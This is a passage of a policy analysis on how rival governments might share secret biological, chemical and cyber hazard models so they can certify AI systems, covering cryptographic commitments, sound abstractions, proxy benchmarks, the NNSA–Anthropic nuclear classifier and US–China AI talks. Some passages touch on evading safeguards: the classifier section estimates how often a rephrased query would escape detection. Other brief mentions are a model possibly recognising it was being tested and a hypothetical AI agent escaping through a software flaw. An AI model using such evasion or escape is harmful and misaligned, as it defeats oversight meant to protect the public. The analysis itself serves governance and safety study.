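Random disclosure is the best remedy for padding. The host publishes a cryptographic commitment to the whole set, and the inspector picks items at random for the host to open. If a tenth of a large set is fake, opening 29 items gives a 95% chance of finding at least one fake. If one item in a hundred is fake, the inspector must open 299 for the same chance.

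Every opened item reveals a real secret to the inspector, and the host can't fairly reuse that item in later tests. Zero-knowledge proofs can sometimes avoid this for software flaws, but not for biology, where somebody would have to run an experiment or trust the records of an old one.

An opened item can also reveal something about the items around it. In an example from Perry and Zhukov, the United States opens parts of one warhead record, revealing that maintenance took place at a site in Texas and identifying the previous record. Because the treaty's rules restrict what can happen between two records, Russia can also work out the warhead's location and status in the earlier one. A hazard model's rules can allow similar inferences. If a stage in an attack has three possible outcomes, and the host reveals that two have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, the third must have a probability of 0.2.

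**Planted items** can be used to check the test set without seeing its contents. Before relying on SecureDNA, its developers checked that it caught sequences from every species on the control lists of the United States, the European Union and the Australia Group, whose members coordinate their export controls. A government could similarly submit an AI system it knows to be dangerous among ordinary ones and see whether the dangerous system fails the test.

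These checks can catch a careless host and some dishonest ones. But a host that expects the checks will include every hazard its rival is likely to know about and leave out the rest. The inspector might know of a missing hazard from its spies, but complaining would reveal what they had found.

### Hazards that a state leaves out

Omission is harder to detect than padding, because a random sample from the set can never include an item that was left out.

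States have strong motives to omit their own weapons. An intelligence agency that uses a software flaw will be reluctant to put it on any list that a rival might steal. A government that listed its own illegal biological weapon would be creating evidence against itself.

Baker describes how international nuclear inspections concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. Governments then strengthened the system, which now also uses tips from national intelligence agencies. The agencies can look for buildings and equipment, but if an official leaves a line out of a database, there may be nothing for them to see.

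SecureDNA's privacy makes omissions harder to notice. Scientists can add new threats without revealing them to the companies, the servers or even one another, so nobody has to know the complete list. This protects the contributors, but it also means nobody can vouch for the whole list. When Baum and colleagues described the system, every hazard in its database was public, so they had not yet tried it with secret entries.

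Two governments could estimate how many hazards they had both missed by using a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose one secret list has 200 hazards and the other has 100, and a private calculation shows that 50 are on both. The first list contains half of the second. If it also contains half of all hazards, there are about 400 in total. The two lists together contain 250, so both governments have missed about 150.

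The estimate assumes that the governments compiled their lists independently. But their scientists read the same journals, so the lists would overlap more than independent lists would, and the estimate would be too low. It also would not reveal a weapon that one side had hidden and the other had never heard of.

Commitments made in advance may be the best way to discourage deliberate omissions. In Perry and Zhukov's system, a country issues a commitment whenever it moves or repairs a warhead, with a proof that the change follows the treaty's rules. Each new record includes a fingerprint of the one before it, so nobody can alter earlier records without detection. At agreed intervals, the other country can ask to see selected details. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies, where the work began, demonstrated a prototype to the State Department in 2023.

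A government could publish a commitment to its hazard set every month in the same way, with a proof that it had removed nothing. When a vendor fixed a flaw, the government could open the old entry to show that the flaw had been in the set. If investigators traced an attack to that government and the flaw used in the attack was not in the set, its rival would have good evidence of cheating. The government might claim that it had learned of the flaw only after the last commitment, but it could not convincingly use that excuse every time.

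Over several years, rivals could build a record of how honest each other's cyber lists had been. This would be much harder for biology. A dangerous sequence or successful experimental result may stay dangerous for decades, so a government could not safely open most of the entries that would prove its honesty.

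## Can a hazard model be made abstract enough to share?

A government that can't safely reveal the entries in a secret biological list could share a model that never contained them. The model would describe attacks too generally to help anyone carry one out, so a rival's experts could read all of it. But a model that omits details can easily produce false certificates, or limits so strict that almost no useful AI system meets them.

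### Leaving out details without being wrong

To avoid false certificates, the simplified model has to be a sound abstraction, which allows for everything the detailed model allows. Dalrymple and colleagues give the formal condition in a footnote. The detailed model has a set of states X and a rule f for how they change. The simplified model has its own states A and its own rule g. A relation a links each detailed state to the simplified states that describe it. The abstraction is sound if

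f ∘ a ⪯ a ∘ g

where each side reads from left to right. On the left, the world takes one step and the modeller then describes the result in simplified terms. On the right, the modeller simplifies the starting state and then lets the simplified model take a step. The symbol ⪯ means that the right-hand side must allow for everything that can happen on the left.

If this holds for one step, it holds for any number. So if harm is impossible in the simplified model, it is also impossible in the detailed one, as long as every harmful state in the detailed model corresponds to a harmful state in the simplified one.

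The price is accuracy. In the earlier three-step attack, uplift is 0.14q, where q is the secret chance of completing the last step. At the true q of 0.1, uplift is 0.014, which is below the limit of 0.02, so the system should pass. To keep q secret, the modeller can replace it with an upper bound that everybody already accepts. The only bound that needs no evidence is 1, and the system then fails, but a lower bound may let it pass:

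| Public upper bound on q | Highest possible uplift | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | Fail |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | Fail |
| 0.2 | 0.028 | Fail |
| 0.14 | 0.0196 | Pass |

Every row is sound, but the abstraction rejects this safe system until the bound is almost as low as 0.14. A rival would learn about as much from that bound, once published, as from a pass on a secret test.

A published bound has one advantage over secret tests, which reveal a little more about q each time. Once the government publishes the bound, anybody can use it to check later systems without learning more about q. But some of those systems will fail unnecessarily, because the bound can overstate their uplift. If a better system raised the chance of completing the first two steps from 0.1 to 0.28, its true uplift would be 0.018, but the bound would give 0.0252.

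A careless abstraction can also lose the connection between two numbers. Suppose the public model puts q between 0.05 and 0.14. The last step is equally hard with and without AI, so uplift is at most (0.24 − 0.1) × 0.14 = 0.0196. If the simplified model records two separate ranges and omits that they describe the same step, the verifier has to assume that q is 0.14 with AI and 0.05 without it. The bound becomes 0.24 × 0.14 − 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0286, and the system fails even though nobody has hidden anything extra.

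The rival also needs a reason to believe the bound. A state could publish a bound of 0.14 when its own records imply that q is 0.3. In principle, the state could commit cryptographically to its detailed model and prove in zero knowledge that the public model is a sound abstraction of it. The proof would show that the two models agree, but not that either is accurate.

There are at least four ways to make a hazard model more abstract:

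| Abstraction | What it hides | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Families of hazards instead of items | Which members of the family are dangerous | The distinction between dangerous and harmless members |
| Stages of an attack with ranges of probability | How to complete each stage | Precision, and sometimes the alternative routes through a stage |
| Tests of related, less dangerous knowledge | The dangerous knowledge | A firm link between the score and actual harm |
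| Unclassified indicators based on classified knowledge | The secrets behind the indicators | Any way for outsiders to see what the indicators miss |

### Families of hazards

A specification can forbid help with any member of certain broad families instead of listing dangerous items. This is sound if every real hazard belongs to one of those families.

In the earlier example of an attack with five stages and six options for each, only 12 of the 7,776 combinations worked. A government could protect the list of 12 by forbidding help with a larger group that contains them:

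| Size of the forbidden family | Share of members that work | Harmless members forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| 7,776 | 1 in 648 | 7,764 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 83 | 988 |
| 120 | 1 in 10 | 108 |

A small family interferes less with honest work but is more useful to an attacker who reads the specification.

The Chemical Weapons Convention already controls some chemicals by family. Its public lists, called schedules, include both individual chemicals and families of chemicals. The members of a family share a basic structure, parts of which may vary within stated limits, so a family can include chemicals that nobody has ever made.

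The Novichok nerve agents show how reluctant states can be to publish even a general description. The Soviet Union developed them in a secret programme late in the Cold War. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist in the programme, helped to reveal it in the early 1990s. Russia prosecuted him for disclosing state secrets but later dropped the case. He published chemical structures in a book in 2008, and the next year the State Department told its diplomats to avoid discussing the book, according to leaked diplomatic cables. In 2013 the scientific advisers to the Chemical Weapons Convention said they had too little information to comment on the agents.

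Officials probably feared that adding the agents to the schedules would confirm Mirzayanov's account and help other states or terrorists. But leaving them off also meant that governments did not have to declare them under the rules for scheduled chemicals.

After the 2018 attack in Salisbury, staying silent about the weapon was much less useful. Later that year the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of chemicals to the schedules. Russia, which denied responsibility for the attack, proposed additions of its own. Member states adopted both proposals by consensus in November 2019, the first time they had added chemicals to the schedules. Rivals therefore agreed on a shared description of a secret weapon, but only after a whistleblower had published a book about it and someone had used it.

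The new families weren't broad enough. They took effect in June 2020, and in August somebody poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny. The convention's inspectorate found a nerve agent that was similar in structure to the newly listed ones but wasn't on the schedules. An AI system could have satisfied a specification based on the schedules while helping somebody make that agent.

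The convention's basic prohibition avoids this gap by banning any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, whether or not the chemical is listed on a schedule. That rule is broad enough and reveals no secrets. But it depends on what people intend to do with a chemical, which a verifier can't determine from a molecule's structure or a chatbot's answer.

### Stages with ranges of probability

Researchers have recently published several models of AI-assisted attacks that use no classified information. To build them, the researchers divide an attack into stages and estimate how likely each stage is to succeed, much as DHS did for bioterrorism.

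Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. Each model multiplies four factors:

- the number of attackers
- the number of attempts each attacker makes per year
- the chance that an attempt succeeds
- the damage from a successful attack.

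The researchers estimate an attack's chance of success by multiplying the chances of completing each necessary tactic, such as getting into a network or moving between its computers. The tactics come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

The researchers considered using attack trees, which lay out possible routes through a particular network, but decided these were the wrong level of abstraction. No single network represents all the others, data about particular networks are scarce, and experts might be unable to supply so many numbers. A model that omits the details of individual networks is also safer to publish, although the researchers weren't trying to protect secrets.

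Murray and colleagues estimated the baseline without AI from published incident data, case studies and expert review. To estimate the effect of AI, they asked nine cybersecurity experts about one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company. The experts looked at test problems of increasing difficulty and estimated how much an AI system that could solve each one would help an attacker. To cover all nine scenarios, the researchers had a language model play five invented experts and used its answers to estimate the effect of AI. A human expert then checked for implausible values.

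In seven of the nine scenarios, current AI raised the expected damage. But in the ransomware scenario, the human experts estimated much larger increases than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions. They also say that much of the data they wanted isn't public, because attackers reveal little about their failures and victims often conceal attacks.

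Biological models can be even more abstract. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimated the risk that an individual or very small group causes an epidemic. His model has six parameters, which nobody could follow as instructions: how many people have a given level of training, what share could do the laboratory work, what share would be caught or stopped, what share would try in a given year, how likely an attack is to start an epidemic, and how many people would die.

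Righetti drew on past cases, comparisons with other rare events, a forecasting survey and interviews with experts. He considered an AI system that enabled another 10% of science and engineering graduates to do the laboratory work and helped people plan attacks. He estimated that, without further safeguards, the system would raise the annual chance of such an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%. Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed the model, and their median estimates were 0.1% without the system and 0.6% with it.

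These estimates have very wide ranges. Righetti's 90% range is 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI system and 0.15% to 13% with it. Suppose a certificate allowed an increase of up to one percentage point a year. His central estimates give an increase of 0.85 points, so the system would pass. But if the true figures were at the top of both ranges, the increase would be more than 11 points. It could be larger still, because a 90% range leaves out a tenth of the possibilities he considered.

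So these published models are abstract enough to share, but they are not sound abstractions, because they contain people's best estimates instead of guaranteed bounds.

### How merging stages can hide risk

A model's structure can also cause it to understate risk. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, divide a biological attack into six stages and multiply the chances of success at each stage. They point out that an attacker can complete some stages in several ways. A model that treats such a stage as a single obstacle with one low probability understates the attacker's chance of success.

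Suppose a stage has three independent routes, each with a 20% chance of working. An attacker who can try all three has a 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8% chance of completing the stage. A modeller who merged the routes and kept the 20% would understate the chance by more than half. If nobody knows whether the routes are independent, the modeller can add the three probabilities and use 60%, which is never too low. Sharing only the total keeps the routes secret, but someone who knows about all of them has to calculate it.

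Merging different attackers causes a similar problem, because their average uplift could meet the limit even though one group exceeds it. A sound model would therefore have to use the group with the highest uplift. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, recommends reporting uplift separately for people with different levels of expertise. Amateurs may gain a lot of information but still fail in the laboratory. States may gain less relative to what they can already do, but a modest improvement could matter more because they have specialist staff and equipment.

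The same review warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests, computer analyses and laboratory experiments. Two governments that agree on the stages of an attack could therefore still produce incompatible uplift estimates for them.

The structure of a model may be easier to share than its numbers. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes setting risk limits with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how probabilities depend on one another. Murray and colleagues use them too. If two governments openly agreed on such a diagram, each could check that no route it knows about is missing, even if a few of the probabilities stayed inside a secure multi-party computation.

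### Tests of related knowledge

Developers often test models for knowledge that someone would need before, or alongside, dangerous information. The best-known such test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), published in 2024. WMDP has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, according to *ICCU* (2026), a paper on making models forget selected information.

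Researchers mainly use WMDP to check whether they have removed hazardous knowledge from a model. They also give the model a general knowledge test to check that they have not removed too much else. Anybody can download the questions, so rival governments could each run WMDP on any model they had access to.

A test like this could in theory support a proof. Suppose nobody can complete an attack without knowing some harmless fact, and someone proves that an AI system neither knows the fact nor can work it out. Then the system can't by itself enable an attacker who doesn't know the fact to complete the attack. But it could still help an attacker who already knows the fact, and there may be another route that doesn't require it. Proving that every route requires the fact would take a hazard model, which the test was supposed to replace.

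A low score also doesn't prove ignorance. Each WMDP question has four options, so a model that guesses should get 25%. On the biology questions, luck alone would typically move that score up or down by about 1.2 percentage points. A model that knew the answers to 40 of them, possibly including the ones that matter most, and guessed the rest would score about 27% on average, which a lucky guesser could also get.

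Removing the relevant training data may not remove the knowledge either. The benchmark comes with a collection of texts that supposedly taught models the hazardous knowledge. *SHRED* (2026), another paper on forgetting, searched those texts for important words from the correct answers. It found at least one match for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many matches were coincidences. The paper concludes that models probably learned much of the tested knowledge elsewhere.

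Scores can also rise without a matching increase in practical help. Anterola and colleagues compare results from a virology test with Anthropic's trials of how much its models help people write biological protocols. The virology score rose from about 38% for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 42% for its successor, Opus 4.6, but evaluators judged the newer model slightly less helpful. The trials were small, and the newer model may have recognised that it was being tested, so the drop might not be real. Still, nobody could have predicted the trial result from the virology score.

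Trials that measure uplift directly are better evidence, but *BioTIER* (2026) describes them as expensive, slow and ethically constrained. It mentions one trial with AI models from mid-2025 that found no statistically significant uplift overall. Many participants, with or without AI, failed to complete the whole task, which made any effect hard to detect.

Proxy tests therefore provide evidence, but not proof, and can help a developer decide which models to examine more closely. A very high score is a useful warning, but a low score is much weaker evidence of safety.

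### A classifier built from nuclear secrets

In one case, a government turned classified knowledge into something an AI developer could use without a security clearance. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after American nuclear weapons, began working with Anthropic in April 2024. NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude models in a secure environment, then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy.

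The agency wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the contents with Anthropic. The company used the list to build a *classifier*, a program that labels conversations as concerning or benign.

Anthropic and the NNSA also had to test the classifier without exchanging secrets or users' private conversations. Anthropic took example prompts from the NNSA and generated hundreds more, some concerning and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports a total of more than 300. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the labels were right. The company then improved the classifier and repeated the process.

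The NNSA could do this despite the no-comment rule for nuclear secrets because it only had to confirm that a conversation was concerning, which doesn't reveal whether the conversation's technical content was correct. Hundreds of such labels could still show roughly what the agency considers concerning, but they reveal much less than corrected answers would.

The classifier detected 94.8% of the concerning test conversations, wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all the conversations correctly. Its only errors were the 5.2% of concerning conversations it missed, so about 73% of the test conversations were concerning. If there were 300 conversations, about 80 were harmless. Zero errors in 80 is encouraging, but the true rate of wrongly flagging harmless conversations could still be almost 4%.

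That matters because very few real conversations are about building nuclear weapons. Suppose 100 conversations in a million are concerning, and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag about 95 conversations correctly and about 10,000 wrongly, so only about one flag in 100 would be right.

By August 2025, Anthropic had applied the classifier to a share of its real traffic, and it raised some false alarms. News from the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of those conversations. A second system, which reviews flagged conversations in groups, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught some deliberately concerning prompts from Anthropic's testers, who hadn't known it was running.

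The missed conversations are a bigger problem for a certificate. If an attacker rephrased a question 20 times and each version had an independent 5.2% chance of escaping detection, at least one would escape about 66% of the time. In practice, Anthropic might close the account after the earlier flags. But the real miss rate could also be higher than 5.2%, because an attacker would probably choose wordings more carefully than the test did, and because the test prompts came from the same source as the signs the classifier was built to recognise.

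It is also unclear how much the NNSA's year of testing could reveal about the list's coverage. The testers may have found few dangerous answers because the models had never learned sensitive nuclear information. A more capable model might give dangerous answers that the list doesn't cover. Outsiders can't check the list's coverage without access to the secrets behind it.

The classifier is still a useful precedent because it shows that officials can turn some classified knowledge into practical guidance. Anthropic planned to share its approach with other leading developers through an industry body. But the method depends on a working relationship between the government and the company. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reported in March 2026 that President Trump had told federal agencies to stop working with Anthropic's technology immediately. If officials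 stop updating the signs, the classifier will gradually become less useful as models and attackers change.

A rival government would have even less reason to rely on such a list, because whoever wrote it, unlike the NNSA, might not want the classifier to work.

### Abstract cyber models are easier to check

Once most users have fixed a software flaw, a government can reveal it and let its rival check whether an abstract model had allowed for it. Suppose the model assumes that a certain AI system can find at most 5% of the flaws in some class. After vendors have fixed 200 such flaws, both governments can test the system on them. They would have to use a version trained before the flaws were published, so that its training data couldn't include them.

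Simulated networks, like those the UK institute uses, provide another check. Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum standard based on a simulated network in which a full attack takes 32 steps. Any model that completes the attack within a fixed amount of computation would trigger stronger safeguards. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in six attempts out of ten, and GPT-5.5 in two.

Anterola and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet set a defensible standard of this kind for biology. No existing test covers a complete attack while also being trusted by the wider research community and still hard enough to distinguish between the best models. Sophisticated attacks have also been too rare to show which experts' estimates are right.

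Fast patching also has a drawback, because cyber models go out of date quickly. Murray and colleagues say that data more than a year old may no longer describe current attacks, and a new AI system can invalidate a bound much sooner. Biological facts last longer, but Anterola and colleagues warn that better design software and automated laboratories are already weakening some practical barriers. Two governments that agreed on an upper bound for a biological stage would therefore also have to agree on when it expires, probably without attack data.

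## What have rival states been willing to share about such hazards?

In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that stop anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both governments wanted to avoid an accidental nuclear war, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* cites the locks as one of several cases in which rivals cooperated on a strategic technology because it served their own interests. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries let foreign observers fly over their territory in unarmed aircraft, using only sensors of an agreed resolution. The United States and China have also agreed to cooperate against cryptocurrency money laundering, because neither can deal with international criminals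 alone.

In the first two cases, governments could share the useful part and keep the dangerous part to themselves. A lock, for example, is separate from the bomb. This is harder with a hazard model because the model is largely a description of the attack.

### Why tests are riskier to share than protocols

The same paper lists four ways in which working on AI safety with a rival could backfire:

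- The research could make the world's most advanced AI systems more capable, including at dangerous tasks.
- It could help the rival catch up.
- It could expose secrets about some other sensitive technology.
- It could give the rival an opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides use.

The third risk is the most relevant to hazard models. To estimate how much damage AI-assisted hackers could do to a country's networks, researchers may need to know those networks in detail, and few governments would want a rival to have that knowledge.

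The researchers then consider four areas of work:

| Area | What a rival might gain | How governments could limit the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Details of chips and data centre security, or a hidden way to fake compliance | Develop the methods openly and reward people who find faults |
| Shared protocols | Rules that favour its own companies | Leave out detailed national security practices |
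| Shared infrastructure | Details of national systems, or computing power for harmful projects | Share only general testing software |
| Evaluations | Sensitive knowledge about hazards, or ways to get more out of AI models | Test less sensitive subjects, such as false or biased content |

They judge verification methods and protocols to be easier for rivals than the last two areas. A verification method checks a claim already made, so the parties can often limit it to facts they all know. Protocols mostly record existing knowledge. For instance, rivals could agree on what counts as an AI incident, or on standards for protecting a model's weights, without describing their own security.

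Evaluations of dangerous abilities are more sensitive, partly because the questions may contain secrets. Evaluators also use special techniques to get the best possible performance out of a model, and a rival could use them to improve its own systems. For example, telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved their performance on many tasks, and some developers now build the instruction into their products. A good test of a dangerous ability also shows anyone trying to create that ability whether they are making progress.

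Two governments could jointly write the proof-checking software for a no-uplift certificate with little risk. Cooperating on the hazard model would be harder, because it would contain the kind of knowledge that makes evaluations sensitive, and it would be most useful where one government knew something the other didn't.

The researchers' advice to test less sensitive subjects gives governments a sensible place to start, but it leaves out weapons. They compared only the risks of cooperation in each area and did not assess which area would bring the greatest benefits.

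### What private experts can discuss

Private citizens from rival states, such as academics, sometimes meet unofficially in *track II* dialogues. *Topics for Track IIs*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists subjects that Americans and Chinese could discuss in such meetings with little risk of leaking sensitive information.

The brief is concerned with leaks about how to build AI systems with stronger offensive or dual-use abilities, and leaks about how strong a country's systems already are. A hazard model could cause the second kind of leak if it included estimates of how much particular AI systems help with each stage of an attack.

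Many of the subjects are general, such as lessons from regulation, norms for publishing research, and limits that no developer should cross. But IAPS also includes possible pathways to catastrophic misuse, which are close to what a hazard model would describe. The participants could probably agree on the main stages of an attack.

The brief is more cautious about testing. It suggests sharing technical details of tests for abilities that could help a misaligned AI system evade human oversight, but it doesn't suggest the same for tests of biological knowledge.

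Private experts without clearances can't leak classified results they have never seen, but they can't use those results to correct a model either.

### Sharing only with allies

Governments share much more with their allies. The United States and Britain have exchanged information about nuclear weapon design since 1958. But American law allowed this only with allies that had already made substantial progress on their own weapons, and Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb in 1957.

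Members of the Australia Group, a less ambitious arrangement covering biological and chemical weapons, exchange information in confidence and publish lists of the pathogens, chemicals and equipment whose export they control. Neither China nor Russia is a member.

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed a broader alliance in which a coalition of democracies would gain a lead in AI, keep key resources such as advanced chips from its adversaries, and later share some of the benefits with countries that supported it. His proposal was about AI in general, but such a coalition could also build a hazard model from its members' combined secrets.

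The model would probably be better than any that one member could write alone, but it would do little to reassure China. If five allied governments endorsed a certificate for it, a Chinese official might believe that all five had looked at the model without believing that they had told the truth about it.

Countries outside the alliance might also see it as an attempt to hold them back. Pakistan warned at the UN Security Council in September 2026 that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology" (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Developing countries have made the same complaint about biological export controls for decades. Pakistan is a founding member of an AI cooperation organisation that China launched in July with 29 countries.

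At the same meeting, Amodei proposed a more inclusive approach. He asked governments to begin with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then to develop ways of verifying each other's commitments. The history of the Biological Weapons Convention suggests that verification will be much harder to achieve than the initial agreements.

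### What states have declared about biological weapons

Under a 1986 agreement, parties to the Biological Weapons Convention exchange annual declarations about their biological work. In 1991 they added national defence research and past offensive programmes to the declarations. Russia admitted in its 1992 declaration that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme, but Western governments thought the account was incomplete.

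This shows that a state may reveal even an illegal weapons programme, at least after a change of government. But the declarations are voluntary in practice, and nobody checks them. Only around half the parties have submitted one in a typical recent year.

The United States, Britain and Russia went further in September 1992, when they agreed to let each other visit biological sites. Western teams visited Russian laboratories that were not officially military, and Russian teams visited sites in Britain and the United States, including some that belonged to drug companies. The three governments couldn't agree on how to visit military sites, which worried the teams most, so the teams never reached them, and the process stalled in the mid-1990s.

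### How secrecy helped to end the protocol

From 1995 to 2001, parties to the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol to verify compliance with it. The draft would have required states to declare certain facilities and accept visits to them, and would have allowed an international body to investigate suspected violations.

In July 2001, the American delegation rejected the draft. It argued that inspectors would not catch a determined cheat, because legitimate laboratories use much of the same equipment as weapons programmes. It also said that visits would endanger national security information and companies' trade secrets.

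These objections support each other, because an inspector who sees enough to tell a vaccine plant from a weapons plant may also learn how the vaccine is made. Many American allies nevertheless supported the draft because they thought even imperfect inspections would make cheating harder.

Weeks later, *The New York Times* revealed the three secret defence projects described earlier. Officials told the newspaper that the need to keep such projects secret was a significant reason for rejecting the protocol. Secrecy was only part of the cause. The governments also disagreed about export controls, and the Americans might have rejected even a protocol that exposed no secrets if they thought it would not work.

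Talks on verifying the Biological Weapons Convention have not recovered, and the convention still has no verification protocol in 2026. In December 2022, the parties set up a working group to consider compliance and verification, among other subjects, and gave it until the end of 2025 to finish. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system "that everyone can trust", but he did not explain how the system would work.

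### The flu studies that nobody could share selectively

Governments could try to give dangerous details only to people who need them. American officials considered this in 2011, after research teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets.

In December 2011, a US government advisory board recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the teams' conclusions but leave out details that would let others repeat the experiments. Scientists and health officials with a good reason to see the full papers would get them separately. Some of these people were monitoring wild viruses for dangerous changes and needed to know which changes to look for.

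But nobody had a system for choosing these people, sending them the details and preventing leaks. A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 concluded that no such system would be ready soon, and favoured publishing the full papers after a delay. The viruses in the studies originally came from Indonesia and Vietnam, so any system would also have had to satisfy countries that supplied dangerous samples and expected something in return.

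Export controls were another obstacle, because the American exemption for published research might not cover details that scientists had withheld. The Dutch government made Fouchier get an export licence before he sent his revised paper to the journal.

In March 2012, the board reviewed revised versions and reversed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. It did so partly because there was no distribution system and partly because it had received new information about the risks and benefits. Both papers appeared in full within three months.

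The episode is a poor precedent for sharing secrets between rivals, since the scientists always wanted to publish. But it does show that governments need to decide who may receive dangerous results before anyone produces them. Otherwise, a team that found an alarming number while building a joint hazard model would have the same argument over who may see it, with a rival government already part of the project.

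### Access for vetted scientists

A later study handled disclosure better. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers and others reported in *Science* that AI design tools could produce altered versions of dangerous proteins that were often missed by the software DNA companies use to screen orders. The researchers had worked privately with the software's makers for months, and most of the affected programs had improved before the paper came out.

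The researchers published their main findings but withheld some of the data and computer code. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a nonprofit in Geneva, holds the withheld material, sorts it into tiers by hazard, and reviews each applicant's identity and purpose before granting access. Microsoft gave the organisation money to keep the service running.

The flu researchers lacked this kind of system in 2012. It probably works best for scientists whose governments have no strong interest in the material, since the organisation can vet applicants but has little power over the states where they work. Chinese law, for example, requires citizens and organisations to support the state's intelligence work. If a rival's scientist received part of a secret hazard model, the government that supplied it would have to assume that the rival's intelligence agencies could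 get it too.

Tiered access would still be useful for parts of a hazard model that the two governments would share with each other but don't want to publish. The obvious candidates are results from privately funded research, which usually aren't classified.

### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

The United States and China began to discuss AI hazards more seriously in 2026, after Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in May to hold government talks. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York and said the United States had proposed a way for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry called this the two countries' first AI dialogue, Roytburg reported, but their officials had held one in Geneva in May 2024.

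Later that month, the White House announced a communication channel for incidents and a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue", which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose.

Paul Triolo, a consultant who specialises in Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that one likely trigger for using the channel would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country. Both governments would have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling the other side. He also thought the channel's durability would depend on how it protected sensitive information.

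Even a simple alert may be difficult to share. Suppose an American AI agent escapes through a previously unknown software flaw and reaches Chinese computers. China would need to know about the flaw to protect itself, but could also use it against others until the software's maker fixed it. An alert without details of the flaw would be safer to send but much less helpful.

On 10 November, Bessent said the United States and China expected to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest either government has come to offering to share anything about how it tests for hazards.

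"Best practices" could mean anything from how long testers should have with a model to how they grade its answers. The term is unlikely to cover the test tasks, because the American benchmark for cyber capabilities is classified. Still, the two governments could learn a lot from each other's procedures, such as testing models with their safeguards removed.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to communicate more to guard against AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The next day, Trump said he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that nobody had announced what the guardrails would be, when the governments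 would negotiate them or how they would apply.

Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

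None of the reported outcomes involves biological hazards, shared test questions or a common hazard model. Neither government appears to have announced that the promised exchange of testing practices took place. The presidents were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, had suggested after the September summit that its modest results might already be close to the most the relationship could support. He argued that the United States leads in AI but China is near enough to think it can catch up. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips in data centres abroad.

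### Why rivals might share a hazard model

Terrorists with a contagious pathogen would threaten both the United States and China, since an epidemic that started in one country could easily reach the other. Both therefore have an interest in denying help to terrorists, even if they are enemies in most other respects.

Rival states may need each other's cooperation to prevent biological and cyber attacks, because an attacker can use whichever country's AI system is most helpful. Chinese developers release the weights of many of their strongest models, and nobody can recall weights once they are released. American officials therefore have a good reason to want those developers to find any biological hazard in a model before releasing it.

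An invented example shows how strong this reason could be. Suppose the annual chance of a terrorist epidemic is 1% if American or Chinese AI systems help with a certain step, and 0.2% if neither do. If only American developers block that help, the chance stays at 1%. It falls to 0.2% if the United States explains the hazard to Chinese developers and they block the help too.

But terrorists might get hold of the explanation, and suppose this would raise the chance to 3%. If the probability of such a leak is ℓ, sharing reduces the risk as long as

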